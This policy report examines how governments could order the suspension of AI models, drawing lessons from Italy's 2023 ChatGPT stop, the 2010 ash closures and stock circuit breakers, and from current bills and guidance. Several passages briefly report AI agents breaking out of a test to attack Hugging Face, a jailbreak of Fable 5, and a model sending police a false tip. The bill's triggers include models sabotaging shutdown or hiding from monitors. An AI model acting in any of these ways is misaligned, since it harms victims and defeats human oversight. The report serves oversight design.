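On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision because the wrong country's regulator had made it. Under EU data protection law, the authority in the member state where a company has its main European office takes the lead on cross-border matters. OpenAI had no recognised European office when the Garante acted in 2023, but Ireland's authority recognised its Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, a few weeks after the Garante opened formal proceedings. The judge held that the Garante should then have passed the case to Ireland, as some other national authorities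 did.

The Garante had argued that it could still punish violations that ended before that date. The judge replied that this would make the choice of regulator depend on the details of each violation, which nobody could settle until the case was nearly over. She did not examine OpenAI's nine other arguments, including its complaint about the size of the fine.

The emergency stop was not before the court, so the judgment is not a ruling against it. The judge noted that EU law lets a national authority take provisional measures in urgent cases even when another country's authority is in charge, but she found no such urgency behind the fine. The Garante got its changes from OpenAI within a month, but its attempt to fine the company took three years and failed on a point of jurisdiction.

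### The ash cloud of April 2010

Volcanic ash can melt inside a jet engine and stick to the turbine blades. In 1982 a British Airways jumbo jet lost power in all four engines after flying through ash over Indonesia, but the crew restarted them and landed. Aviation authorities settled on a simple rule that aircraft should avoid all ash, according to the volcanology blog Volcan01010 (2011).

That rule causes little disruption when pilots can fly around a plume. But when Iceland's Eyjafjallajökull volcano erupted in April 2010, winds spread thin ash across so much of Europe that pilots could not avoid it. National authorities in more than 20 countries closed airspace, which in effect shut some 300 airports, according to FlightGlobal. At the peak, on 17 and 18 April, air traffic was down 79%.

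The disruption spread much further. IATA's *The Impact of Eyjafjallajokull's Volcanic Ash Plume* (2010), a briefing from the airlines' trade association, estimates that the closures grounded just under 30% of the world's scheduled passenger capacity at their height. The closures disrupted more than 100,000 flights and 10 million passenger journeys between 15 and 22 April, according to Eurocontrol statistics published by the SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European air traffic research partnership.

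Estimates of the cost vary, probably in large part because they count different things. Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of Air Travel Restrictions* (2010), which the aircraft maker Airbus commissioned, puts the first week's loss to the world economy at about $4.7 billion, or roughly $470 for each disrupted journey. The BBC's *Iceland volcano pumps a different ash* (2011) gives losses of €1.5 billion to €2.5 billion, and slides from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) give about €4 billion.

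### How regulators replaced the rule

Officials couldn't weigh that cost against the danger, because nobody had agreed how much ash an engine could tolerate. Within days, Britain's aviation regulator consulted engine manufacturers and set a working limit. On 20 April it allowed flights through air containing up to 2 milligrams of ash per cubic metre, and other European authorities adopted similar rules. In May it raised the limit to 4 milligrams for flights that met extra conditions.

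The limit doubled within a month, so the first number was clearly a cautious judgement, not a physical boundary. It was still far more useful than a limit of zero, because it let airlines return to most of the sky while authorities kept aircraft out of the densest ash.

British officials could have started that work earlier. Despite warnings, the government decided in 2009 to drop this kind of eruption from its assessment of major risks, according to The Independent's *Government failed to act on volcanic ash threat, say MPs*. The parliamentary committee that made this finding also criticised the government for often seeking scientific advice only after an emergency had begun (UK Parliament, *Committee publishes report on scientific advice and evidence in emergencies*, 2011).

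Transport ministers agreed further measures on 4 May 2010, according to the European Commission's *Volcanic ash disruption* (2011). A standing crisis group of governments, air traffic controllers, airlines and airports followed on 19 May, and aviationnews.eu describes its first real test. In April 2011, European aviation bodies held an exercise simulating an eruption, and such exercises have since become routine.

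A month after that rehearsal, another Icelandic volcano, Grímsvötn, erupted. Authorities now classed contamination as low (up to 2 milligrams), medium (2 to 4) or high (above 4). Airlines largely decided for themselves whether to fly, BBC's *Q&A* reported, although each country could still close its airspace. On 24 May airlines cancelled about 500 of the 29,000 flights expected across Europe, or 1.7%, according to EUROCONTROL's *Update on European air traffic situation following Grimsvotn eruption* (2011).

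*Statement to the press by Vice-President Kallas on Grimsvötn volcanic ash* (Kallas, 2011) credited the new "graduated response". Kallas was the European Commission's vice-president for transport, so he had an interest in praising it, and the two eruptions were also different. The BBC's science report noted that the 2011 ash was probably coarser and so would fall out of the air faster, and that the winds were keeping it away from most of Europe.

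The better argument for the new system, made by the blog Volcan01010, is that even an exact repeat of the 2010 eruption would have caused a fraction of the disruption, because the old rule had closed so much airspace containing very little ash. But the blog also questions whether forecasters can place the boundaries between zones with confidence. ATC Network's *Volcanic Déjà vu* (2011) reports that Ryanair attacked the British weather service's forecasts during both eruptions. Under the new rule, the dispute between airlines and officials shifted from whether to close the sky at all to where the ash was.

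### Trading halts in China and the United States

A stock exchange can use a circuit breaker, which halts trading automatically when prices fall too far. The pause gives traders time to check the news and find money to buy shares. It also stops people from selling, so they may try to sell before it begins.

China introduced a market-wide rule for halting stock trading on 1 January 2016. If the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved 5% from the previous day's close, trading stopped for 15 minutes. If it moved 7%, trading stopped for the rest of the day. The index hit both limits on Monday 4 January, the first trading day of the year. It hit both again on Thursday, and the market closed less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

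The United States has three limits for stock trading, set at falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500 index. A 7% or 13% fall stops trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens in the last 35 minutes of the day, and a 20% fall closes the market until the next day. As the pandemic spread in March 2020, the index reached the 7% limit on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, but it never reached the 13% limit.

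The gap between limits matters because the closer they are, the smaller the further drop needed to reach the second one. A Chinese index that had fallen from 100 to 95 needed to lose only another 2.1% of its value to reach 93, which would close the market. An American index that had fallen from 100 to 93 needed to lose another 6.5% to reach 87, which would trigger a second halt.

Suppose that, once trading resumes, prices move up and down at random with a standard deviation of 3% by the end of the day, which is plausible on a very bad day. The chance of touching a limit at some point is then about twice the chance of finishing the day below it:

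- **China's second limit:** a 24% chance of finishing below it, so about a 48% chance of touching it.
- **The American second limit:** a 1.6% chance of finishing below it, so about a 3% chance of touching it.

These figures don't account for how people react to the limits. A fund manager in Shanghai who has to raise cash by the evening sees a nearly even chance that the market will shut before she can sell, whereas in New York she could reasonably expect to have the rest of the day. In Shanghai she therefore sells immediately, as do others in her position, and their selling pushes the price towards the 7% limit. Economists call this the magnet effect.

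The theory has good support. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Hui Chen and colleagues, uses a mathematical model of a market with a trading halt. It finds that the halt lowers prices and makes them more volatile before it is triggered, and that prices become more likely to hit the limit as they approach it. When China's regulator suspended its rule, it said the halts had produced a magnet effect but weren't the main cause of the fall. Investors were also worried about a weakening currency and the expected end of a ban on sales by large shareholders.

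Something similar had happened on American exchanges on 27 October 1997. Their rules halted trading if the Dow Jones index fell by 350 points, and again if it fell by 550. That day, those limits meant falls of about 4.5% and 7.1%, close to the limits China set in 2016. The index reached the first limit in mid-afternoon, and trading stopped for half an hour. Within 25 minutes of the restart, the index reached the second limit and the market closed early. Regulators widened the limits the following year.

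The evidence that the American halts helped in 2020 is weaker. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and recommended keeping the same limits. Its members were partly judging their own system, and nobody can know how those four days would have gone without it. On 16 March the index finished 12% down, one percentage point short of the second limit. But the American rule didn't add to a rush of selling that closed the market, the problem that led China to drop its rule.

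### What separated the workable stops

The table puts the June order beside the earlier cases.

| Stop | What people needed to know to obey | What would end it | Was there a step short of a full stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Where a user was connecting from | Seven conditions, set after 12 days | No |
| European airspace, 2010 | Which airspace was closed | The ash clearing, then a numerical limit | Not for the first five days |
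| Chinese shares, 2016 | Whether the market was open | A fixed time | Yes, but too close to the full stop |
| American shares, 2020 | Whether the market was open | A fixed time | Yes, with a wide gap |
| The June order, 2026 | Each user's nationality | No published condition | No |

In every earlier case, the people affected already had the information they needed to obey. Airlines could ground their planes without finding out anything about their passengers. This spared bystanders outside the affected area or market, but it did not help those inside. The airspace closure, for example, was very easy to obey but extremely expensive.

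An intermediate step helped only when it was far enough from the final one. The ash limits gave airlines a large middle range where they could fly with precautions. China's market also had an intermediate step, a 15-minute pause, but it came so close to the point at which the market would close that the pause became a reason to sell.

The authorities also differed in how soon they changed a rule that was failing. China's regulator dropped its rule after four trading days, and Europe's aviation authorities changed theirs after five days of closure, both when the damage was obvious. The harm from withdrawing an AI model is less visible, because much of it is work that people do more slowly or not at all. Without visible damage such as crowded airports, officials might keep a bad rule for longer.

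### Where the comparison with AI fails

People can measure ash and share prices. Forecasters and airlines disagreed about how much ash was over Scotland, but a research aircraft could fly there and sample it. A stock index is published every few seconds, and buyers and sellers accept the same number. Anthropic and the government had no agreed measure of how severe the June jailbreak was, so if a rule had stopped models above a certain severity score, they would mostly have argued about the score instead.

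A dangerous model also differs from ash because attackers can respond to a rule, as investors can in a falling market. If officials announce on Monday that they may withdraw a model on Friday, anyone who wants to misuse it has four days to rush to do so, just as the fund manager rushed to sell. Notifying the company privately avoids much of this problem but leaves customers unprepared.

Closing the airspace or the exchange also stopped nearly everyone who was exposed to the danger, but an attacker who loses access to one company's model can try another's. A 15-minute trading halt gives traders enough time to read the news, while engineers may need weeks to investigate a jailbreak and fix the flaw behind it. Restarting automatically after a fixed time would be much riskier for a model than for an exchange, because the flaw might still be there.

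In Italy, the Garante avoided the measurement problem by asking for specific actions rather than proof that ChatGPT was safe. Officials could have done the same in June by asking for a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in, say, 99% of test attempts. The government's testers could have checked that even while the two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. But a company could pass such a test without removing the threat, just as a child can get past an age check by entering a false birthday.

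## What should an emergency procedure contain?

An emergency procedure for AI models needs about ten parts, but only a few delay the first action. Officials can prepare some before an emergency and complete others once the model is offline. No existing design has all ten. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, offers a good range of measures but probably wouldn't have covered the June flaw. The EU's AI Act covers such flaws, although its ordinary steps are slow. Three American agencies published careful advice in October 2026 on restarting a system after an incident, but companies don't have to follow it.

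### What officials can prepare in advance

A trigger is the set of facts that allows officials to act. In June nobody had agreed how bad a jailbreak had to be to justify action, so the two sides argued about that during the emergency. Writing the trigger beforehand avoids that delay, but its breadth is hard to get right. Officials have to wait until someone is harmed if the trigger requires actual harm, but they can restrict almost every frontier model if any worrying ability is enough. A reasonable middle course would be to require evidence that ordinary users can get a seriously dangerous ability that they couldn't get elsewhere. The new severity scales for jailbreaks are meant to measure this.

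The trigger also has to cover both misuse and loss of control, because a rule written for one can easily miss the other. Misuse means people directing a model to do harm, as officials feared in June. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous AI, which is roughly what happened in the Hugging Face breach.

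Graded measures are a fixed range of responses, from a request for information up to full shutdown. For a hosted model the range might be:

1. Ask the developer for information.
2. Block particular accounts or one type of request.
3. Send risky kinds of request to an older model.
4. Limit the model to vetted customers.
5. Suspend it for everyone.

With a range of steps like this, officials won't resort to a shutdown just because nothing else is ready. Choosing a step takes minutes, but they could lose a day finding out that the one they chose was too weak. They should therefore be free to start at any step if they can explain why the lower ones wouldn't work.

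Exemptions keep a model available to people who would suffer most without it, such as security teams and hospitals. If officials agree on the list before a launch, nobody has to wait two weeks for an exemption, as about a hundred organisations did in June. But each exempt organisation gives an attacker another way to reach the model, and officials who choose the names can reward their friends. Exemptions make sense only when the danger is misuse. If the model itself is behaving dangerously, it is as dangerous in a hospital as anywhere else, and the hospital needs a backup instead.

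### What has to happen in the first hours

Before officials act on a warning, someone other than the developer and the person who reported the flaw should try to reproduce the flaw. This guards against an order based on a misunderstood or second-hand report. Testers who already have the prompts might need an afternoon to run them on the suspect model and on a rival. That would be enough to reject a mistaken report, but not to establish how much else the same technique can get the model to do.

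Finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks, according to the *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies. The guidebook recommends that every system have a short-term containment plan, written before deployment, for what to do with the system until the cause is found.

Officials should also ask the company whether it can carry out the order as worded, how long that would take and who else would lose access. With one phone call in June, they would have learned that Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) describes a similar problem inside companies, where failing to see how far an incident reaches can lead to "excessive system-wide suspension". A company that dislikes an order has a reason to exaggerate the difficulty, so it would be better to collect the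 answers before any emergency, as part of the containment plan.

The length of notice should depend on urgency. If attackers are already using a flaw, even an hour may be too long. If the flaw still seems to be secret, two days' notice would let customers switch to another model before their software stops working. Notice slows the government more directly than any other part of the procedure, because each hour of notice delays action by an hour.

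The order should come with written reasons. On a single page, officials could name the trigger, summarise the evidence and explain why a milder measure wouldn't be enough. In June, they could have used such a page to tell Anthropic about any suspicion of Chinese access. Secret evidence can go in an annex for staff with security clearance. Writing the page would delay the order by only about an hour, and other developers would learn from it what standard they have to meet.

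### What can wait until the model is offline

An appeal lets the company get a mistake corrected without having to win officials' goodwill. It doesn't delay emergency action if the order stays in force during the appeal. The appeal needs a short deadline, since a ruling after six months is of little use against an order that lasts 18 days. It also needs a judge who didn't issue the order.

An expiry date prevents a restriction from continuing just because nobody has acted to end it. Lutnick's order applied until further notice. With a limit of seven days, he would have had to justify it again on 19 June and 26 June, by which time he knew much more. However, an official could miss the deadline and let a dangerous model come back by default. One remedy would be for the next less restrictive measure to replace an expired order, so that a suspended model returned only to vetted customers.

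The conditions for lifting a stop specify what the company must repair. Officials may be unable to set them on the first day if nobody yet knows what repairs are possible, but two or three days should usually be enough for a first version. Italy's regulator took 12 days to set its conditions for ChatGPT. The stop itself can take effect before the conditions are ready.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

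Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026. The bill applies to an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

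These companies would have to keep the ability to stop a model from answering, cut off users' access, shut the model down, or suspend a particular account, user or "use pattern". The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, within 90 days of the bill becoming law. The department would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version.

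Any developer of a hosted model can already turn it off, so a basic off switch adds little. The ability to suspend a particular pattern of use is more valuable, because it would let the government issue a narrow order in the first hours of an emergency.

An emergency order would work like this:

1. The secretary of homeland security consults the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and determines that a "covered incident" has occurred.
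2. The secretary orders the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.
3. The company obeys as soon as practicable, preserves the model's weights and records, tells users where it can, and confirms that it has acted.
4. The department verifies this by audit or inspection, and the secretary reports to Congress.
5. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails.
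6. The company has 60 days from the order to petition the federal appeals court in Washington.

Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company, rather than the government, would carry out the order, and that Homeland Security would have no direct access to the company's servers.

Under the bill, the department could fine a company, after notice and a hearing, up to $2 million for each day of a violation, or $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. One continuing breach of an 18-day order could cost at most $360 million, however many users the company wrongly admitted. Export law sets its fines per violation, so wrongly admitting 4,000 users could cost a company about $1.5 billion. A technical defect wouldn't count as a violation under the bill if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it. A company could therefore try a narrow restriction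 first and repair its mistakes.

The bill's weaknesses concern what happens after the secretary issues an order. The secretary would judge the first appeal against their own decision. Only the company that received the order could appeal under the bill, so a customer like Legion LegalTech couldn't. The bill sets no expiry date for the order and no conditions for lifting it, and it doesn't require the secretary to give the company written reasons. It requires a report to Congress explaining the decision but sets no deadline for it.

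The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). House Democrats had just elected Lieu chair of their caucus, and he wanted Congress to pass the bill before the session ended. If Congress doesn't, he will have to reintroduce the bill in January.

### Would the bill have covered the June flaw?

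In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Rep. Ted Lieu's office complains that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" in June, and presents the bill as an answer to both that episode and the Hugging Face breach.

The text doesn't bear this out for June. Officials could issue an order only after one of four kinds of incident:

- sabotage of an instruction to shut a model down, or interference with it
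- conduct that the developer or operator didn't intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of damage
- a model hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown system
- a loss of control, in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

In June the worry was that people could use prompts to get past a model's filters, and that it would then do what they asked. Nobody reported deaths or large losses. Government lawyers could argue that a jailbroken copy of Fable 5 was pursuing an unintended goal because Anthropic never intended the model to write attack code, but this stretches the idea of losing control. The bill also excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Amazon's researchers found the flaw by testing. That exclusion wouldn't have applied if a hostile group had used the technique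 on real targets, but officials would still have needed either that argument or $100 million of damage.

The revenue test also leaves a gap for new models. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, so neither earned anything in 2025. If each model counts as a separate technology, a company's newest and most capable model will usually fall outside the law for its first months on sale. Treating the whole Claude family as one technology would avoid this. Homeland Security could settle the question when it updates the definitions, which the bill requires it to do every year.

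The Hugging Face breach fits only a little better. Broadband Breakfast points out that it began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI hadn't released, while the bill covers models that companies offer to others. But the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and agents that have broken out are arguably no longer in one.

The bill would allow an emergency order only after an incident has occurred. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in support of the bill that it would let the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk" of catastrophe, but the bill uses "credible risk" in the part on which abilities companies must maintain, not as a condition for emergency orders. Congress could make the June flaw grounds for an order by allowing orders on credible risk too, but this would give the government a much wider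 power. As drafted, the bill would also leave the Commerce Department's export powers unchanged, so a future secretary with a similar worry could send the same letter again.

### The EU AI Act

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose AI models, a category that includes the models behind chatbots. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have another year, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The Act provides for a sequence of steps:

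- **Article 91:** The Commission asks the developer for documents and information.
- **Article 92:** If that isn't enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
- **Article 93:** The Commission can ask the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- **Article 101:** The Commission can fine a developer that breaks its duties or refuses these requests.

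The law firm CMS noted that under the draft rules for evaluations, the Commission could demand access to a model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure. That would let its experts test the model with its safeguards removed, which outsiders using the public version can't do.

*Article 101*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, caps the fine at 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million cap applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

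The Act handles notice well. It gives developers the procedural rights in the EU's 2019 regulation on product checks (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 94*). Under that regulation, authorities must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before imposing it. In urgent cases they can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

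These powers would suit the June flaw better than the Kill Switch Act, because the EU AI Act's concept of systemic risk includes serious harm from misuse. A restriction would also apply to the EU market, so a company could largely comply by blocking connections from EU countries, as OpenAI did with connections from Italy. But the Commission can demand measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, and experts are unlikely to finish an evaluation over a weekend.

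Faster action may be possible in some cases. LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings* reported that the draft procedural rules included interim measures for urgent cases. The final rules took effect on 10 August. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises them, from the selection of experts to the developer's access to the file, but does not list interim measures.

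If a developer offers to fix a systemic risk, Article 93(3) lets the Commission make the offer binding and close the matter. Lutnick's letter of 30 June similarly tied the lifting of controls to Anthropic's commitments, but the EU procedure follows a published rule. The Commission doesn't appear to have restricted a general-purpose model or fined a developer under these powers yet, so nobody knows how quickly it can use them.

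### The October 2026 incident practices

The ten voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October are meant for companies that train and test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes five phases:

- **Prepare:** Give agents only the access they need, build ways to stop them quickly, and assume they will often find any gap in the controls.
- **Detect:** Watch the model and the systems around it, and place "canaries", which are traps that raise an alarm when an agent goes where it shouldn't.
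- **Respond:** Preserve the evidence, shut down the affected agents automatically and pause similar ones.
- **Recover:** Rebuild from verified copies and check that the monitors and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting.
- **Report:** Tell the people affected and the government, and share details publicly where appropriate.

The agencies' advice on the recovery phase is the most useful for an emergency procedure. They advise a company to check that its new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. The company should also record its decision to restart and the remaining risk. In June, the equivalent check would have been to run Amazon's prompts against the repaired Fable 5.

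The guidance doesn't cover the June flaw. The agencies define a control incident as significant "uninstructed" action by an agent, and they treat anything a hostile user tricks an agent into doing as instructed. A jailbreak therefore isn't a control incident, however much damage it does. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering separate guidance on misuse and malfunction, which may fill this gap.

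A co-founder of the security company Mitiga criticises the same definition in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. He counts roughly 30 cases that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. About half reached an outside party, and he objects that the guidance isn't written for those victims. His company sells security services, so he has an interest in the subject, but two of his examples involve strikingly long delays. OpenAI notified Australia of a breach 84 days after it happened, and Anthropic took 72 days to detect that one of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

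Delays like these matter more than the speed of any order, because officials can't respond to an incident that nobody has told them about. The Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. That is sensible for a full account but much too long for a first warning, since the attack on Hugging Face was over in three days.

The table sets the three designs against the list of parts.

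| Part | AI Kill Switch Act | EU AI Act | October practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Harm or loss of control that has already occurred | Breach of duties, or systemic risk | Significant uninstructed action by an agent |
| Independent check | Consultation with two other officials | Evaluation, possibly by outside experts | Human checks and outside auditors |
| Graded measures | Yes | Yes, up to recall | Yes, for the company's own agents |
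| Check with the company | None, but it must keep its controls ready | Optional talks before a request | Not needed |
| Notice | None before the order | Usually ten working days, less if urgent | Not needed |
| Exemptions | None | None | None |
| Written reasons | To Congress, with no deadline | To the company | Company's own report |
| Appeal | To the same secretary, then a court | To the EU courts | Not needed |
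| Expiry date | None | None | Not needed |
| Conditions for lifting | None | Binding commitments can close a case | Detailed checks before restart |

Several entries for the October practices read "not needed" because the company stops its own agents and nobody orders it to.

The Kill Switch Act has an advantage the table doesn't show. Homeland Security would issue the order, so CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, could check the evidence without judging its own department's decision. But the secretary of homeland security would only have to consult the commerce secretary, and could ignore the advice.

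### Amodei's proposal and the risk of abuse

On 10 June, two days before the June order, Dario Amodei asked for a stronger power than any of these in an essay called "Policy on the AI Exponential". He proposed that qualified third parties test frontier models before release. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists four areas for the tests: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other risks. Under his proposal, a government agency could block a model that presented unacceptable risks, or withdraw one already on sale. Amodei compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration inspects aircraft.

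Mandatory tests might not have prevented the June dispute, since Fable 5 would probably have passed them. A rule requiring a third-party assessment is easy to follow in the months before a release but very hard in an emergency on a Friday afternoon, so the agency would need a separate, quicker rule for models already in use.

Axios's *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. The suspicion is reasonable even if Amodei is sincere, because an established company can afford compulsory testing much more easily than a new one.

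A more basic objection is that officials will misuse any power to stop a model. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute said the Kill Switch Act was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve an emergency, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He also warned of "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's standard and then stop trying to do better.

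Recent evidence supports the fear of misuse. In August a federal judge found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic in the separate Pentagon dispute. In his essay, Amodei asked for "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Rozenshtein, who called the June letter "standardless", thinks Congress has to provide the standards and the process.

Supporters of a statute can reply that officials already have the power to stop a model in practice. In June, officials used a law written for other purposes to stop two models, and no court reviewed the action. A statute that defined the trigger, required written reasons and allowed an appeal would at least give judges requirements to enforce.

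This reply works only if the new law replaces the use of export controls to shut down hosted models. If it doesn't, officials could choose whichever power had fewer limits, and a clear legal basis might make them more willing to order shutdowns than they were in June. Congress could address this by barring the use of export controls for that purpose whenever the new procedure applies.

### Should review come before or after the stop?

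People who worry about fast-moving attacks want officials to act first. According to MeriTalk, participants in a NIST workshop warned that automated attacks and failing agents may move faster than human responders. Others want somebody to check the evidence before a model goes offline, because they worry about mistakes and misuse.

To use invented numbers, suppose a warning about a model has a 20% chance of being right and takes one day to check. If the warning is right, each day the model stays online causes $50 million of harm. Each day offline costs the company and its customers $5 million.

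Checking first means a 20% chance of losing $50 million, an expected loss of $10 million. Stopping first costs $5 million for the day, so it is the better choice. If the warning had only a 5% chance of being right, the expected loss from checking first would fall to $2.5 million, and it would be better to leave the model running. The expected losses from the two options are equal when that chance is 10%.

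Now suppose officials stop the model first and the warning is false. The stop costs $5 million if a review finds the mistake after one day, but $90 million if nobody reviews the decision for 18 days. Since there is an 80% chance that the warning is false, a review after one day instead of 18 saves $68 million on average, while choosing the right sequence saves only $5 million. Both sides therefore have more to gain from a firm deadline for the review than from winning the argument about whether the stop or the review should come first.

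If an official shuts down a model before the review, they will be reluctant to admit a mistake, so someone else needs to do the review. A late review also can't undo some immediate damage, such as a customer switching to a competitor for good.

Before a launch, nobody depends on the model and a day's delay does far less harm, so officials have time for a full assessment and a hearing before they block anything. A company should also have an automatic stop ready in case its own agents attack somebody, because the attack may be over before an official can consult two colleagues and sign an order.

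## How can a procedure be tested before it is needed?

Officials can rehearse an emergency procedure by talking it through, having a company carry out a mock order, replaying old cases, or making decisions on real reports without carrying them out. Each method exposes different weaknesses. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, ran two AI exercises in 2024, but they mainly covered information sharing and joint response, and didn't test withdrawing a model from its users. A proposal put to the British Parliament in 2026 would require shutdown drills for the companies that receive an order but not for the officials who issue it.

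### Four kinds of test

In a **tabletop exercise**, the people responsible spend a few hours talking through a simulated emergency and making the decisions it requires. It's cheap, and it quickly shows who lacks authority or information. Officials could have learned from one in May 2026 that Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality. But participants don't have to carry out their decisions, so if an engineer wrongly says she could block certain accounts within an hour, the exercise won't reveal the mistake.

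A **live drill** tests whether engineers can carry out an order. The company sets up a copy of its service with made-up accounts, and officials send a mock order for the engineers to follow. Some accounts should reach the model through cloud resellers or other firms' software, where delays and mistakes seem most likely. No real customer loses access, but for that reason the drill provides little evidence of how a shutdown would affect a hospital.

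A **replay** tests judgement by giving assessors the facts of a past case in the order officials learned them and asking them to decide at each stage what to do. The cases have to include false alarms, or a team that always orders a shutdown would get full marks. Organisers would also have to disguise well-known cases such as the June order. Companies can replay their own incidents. OpenAI took a week after the attack on Hugging Face to find that its agents were probably responsible, so a useful replay would give a developer's staff the victim's logs and time how long they take to recognise their own system.

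In a **trial run**, officials handle real reports as they arrive and write down what they would have ordered, but don't order it. The jailbreak reports that Anthropic receives through HackerOne would be a good source. After six months, officials would know how many reports to expect and how often their first impression was wrong. They wouldn't learn how a company reacts to an order, and they would need a rule for ending the trial if a report turned out to be a real emergency.

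### CISA's exercises

CISA held its first AI exercise at a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia. The four-hour exercise brought together more than 50 AI experts from government and industry, according to CISA. Participants worked out how their organisations would share information and respond together to a simulated cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system.

CISA planned to put the lessons from its AI tabletop exercises into a playbook, and used the second exercise to test a draft with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists the aims, including examining how companies handle a multi-stage AI incident and finding weaknesses in their response plans. CISA made the scenarios available for others to reuse. The summary includes no measured results, such as how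 long a team took to confirm an incident.

In exercises like these, the participants presumably all want to stop the attack, but in June the company and the government disagreed about whether there was an emergency. A rehearsal for that situation needs people to play a chief executive who refuses and a customer whose software has just stopped working.

Later preparation included a NIST workshop on managing AI incidents in May 2026. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST's October guidance for developers builds on that workshop and on its testing centre's experience of running secure tests of frontier models. Those tests examine the models and their safeguards, but do not give officials practice in deciding what to do with the results.

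### A British proposal for compulsory exercises

Some British MPs already wanted a shutdown power before the June order. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government close data centres hosting dangerous AI. The Labour MP Alex Sobel was its lead sponsor and had 11 co-sponsors by 3 June, including two Conservatives (parliamentary record, Sobel 2026, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*).

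The Commons debated the bill on 16 June, four days after Fable 5 went offline. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science and technology committee, cited the American order as an example of a foreign decision that could derail the British government's digital plans, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). A British off switch wouldn't solve that problem. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* similarly argues that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology.

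In August Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a revised version in the House of Lords. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) gives the text. A minister could direct the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system that a substantial number of people in the UK or essential services can use. Data centre operators and AI providers would have to:

- install the equipment they need to obey such a direction
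- give the minister a secure channel for sending it
- hold regular emergency exercises, to check that they can receive a direction safely and carry it out
- report on the incident and take steps to prevent a repeat before they resume operations.

Breaking these rules would be a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. Sobel's version put the duties only on data centre operators. Adding AI providers is sensible, since an operator may not know which servers run a particular model.

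Companies need a way to verify that an emergency direction is genuine, because anyone who can forge a shutdown order can take down a service that hospitals depend on. Some drills should therefore begin with a fake order, and the company passes if it refuses to obey.

The clause's main weakness is that it doesn't require ministers or officials to rehearse anything. A data centre could pass every exercise by shutting down promptly, even if the order was a mistake. In June Anthropic carried out the shutdown within hours, and the harder questions were whether to order it and how broadly it should apply.

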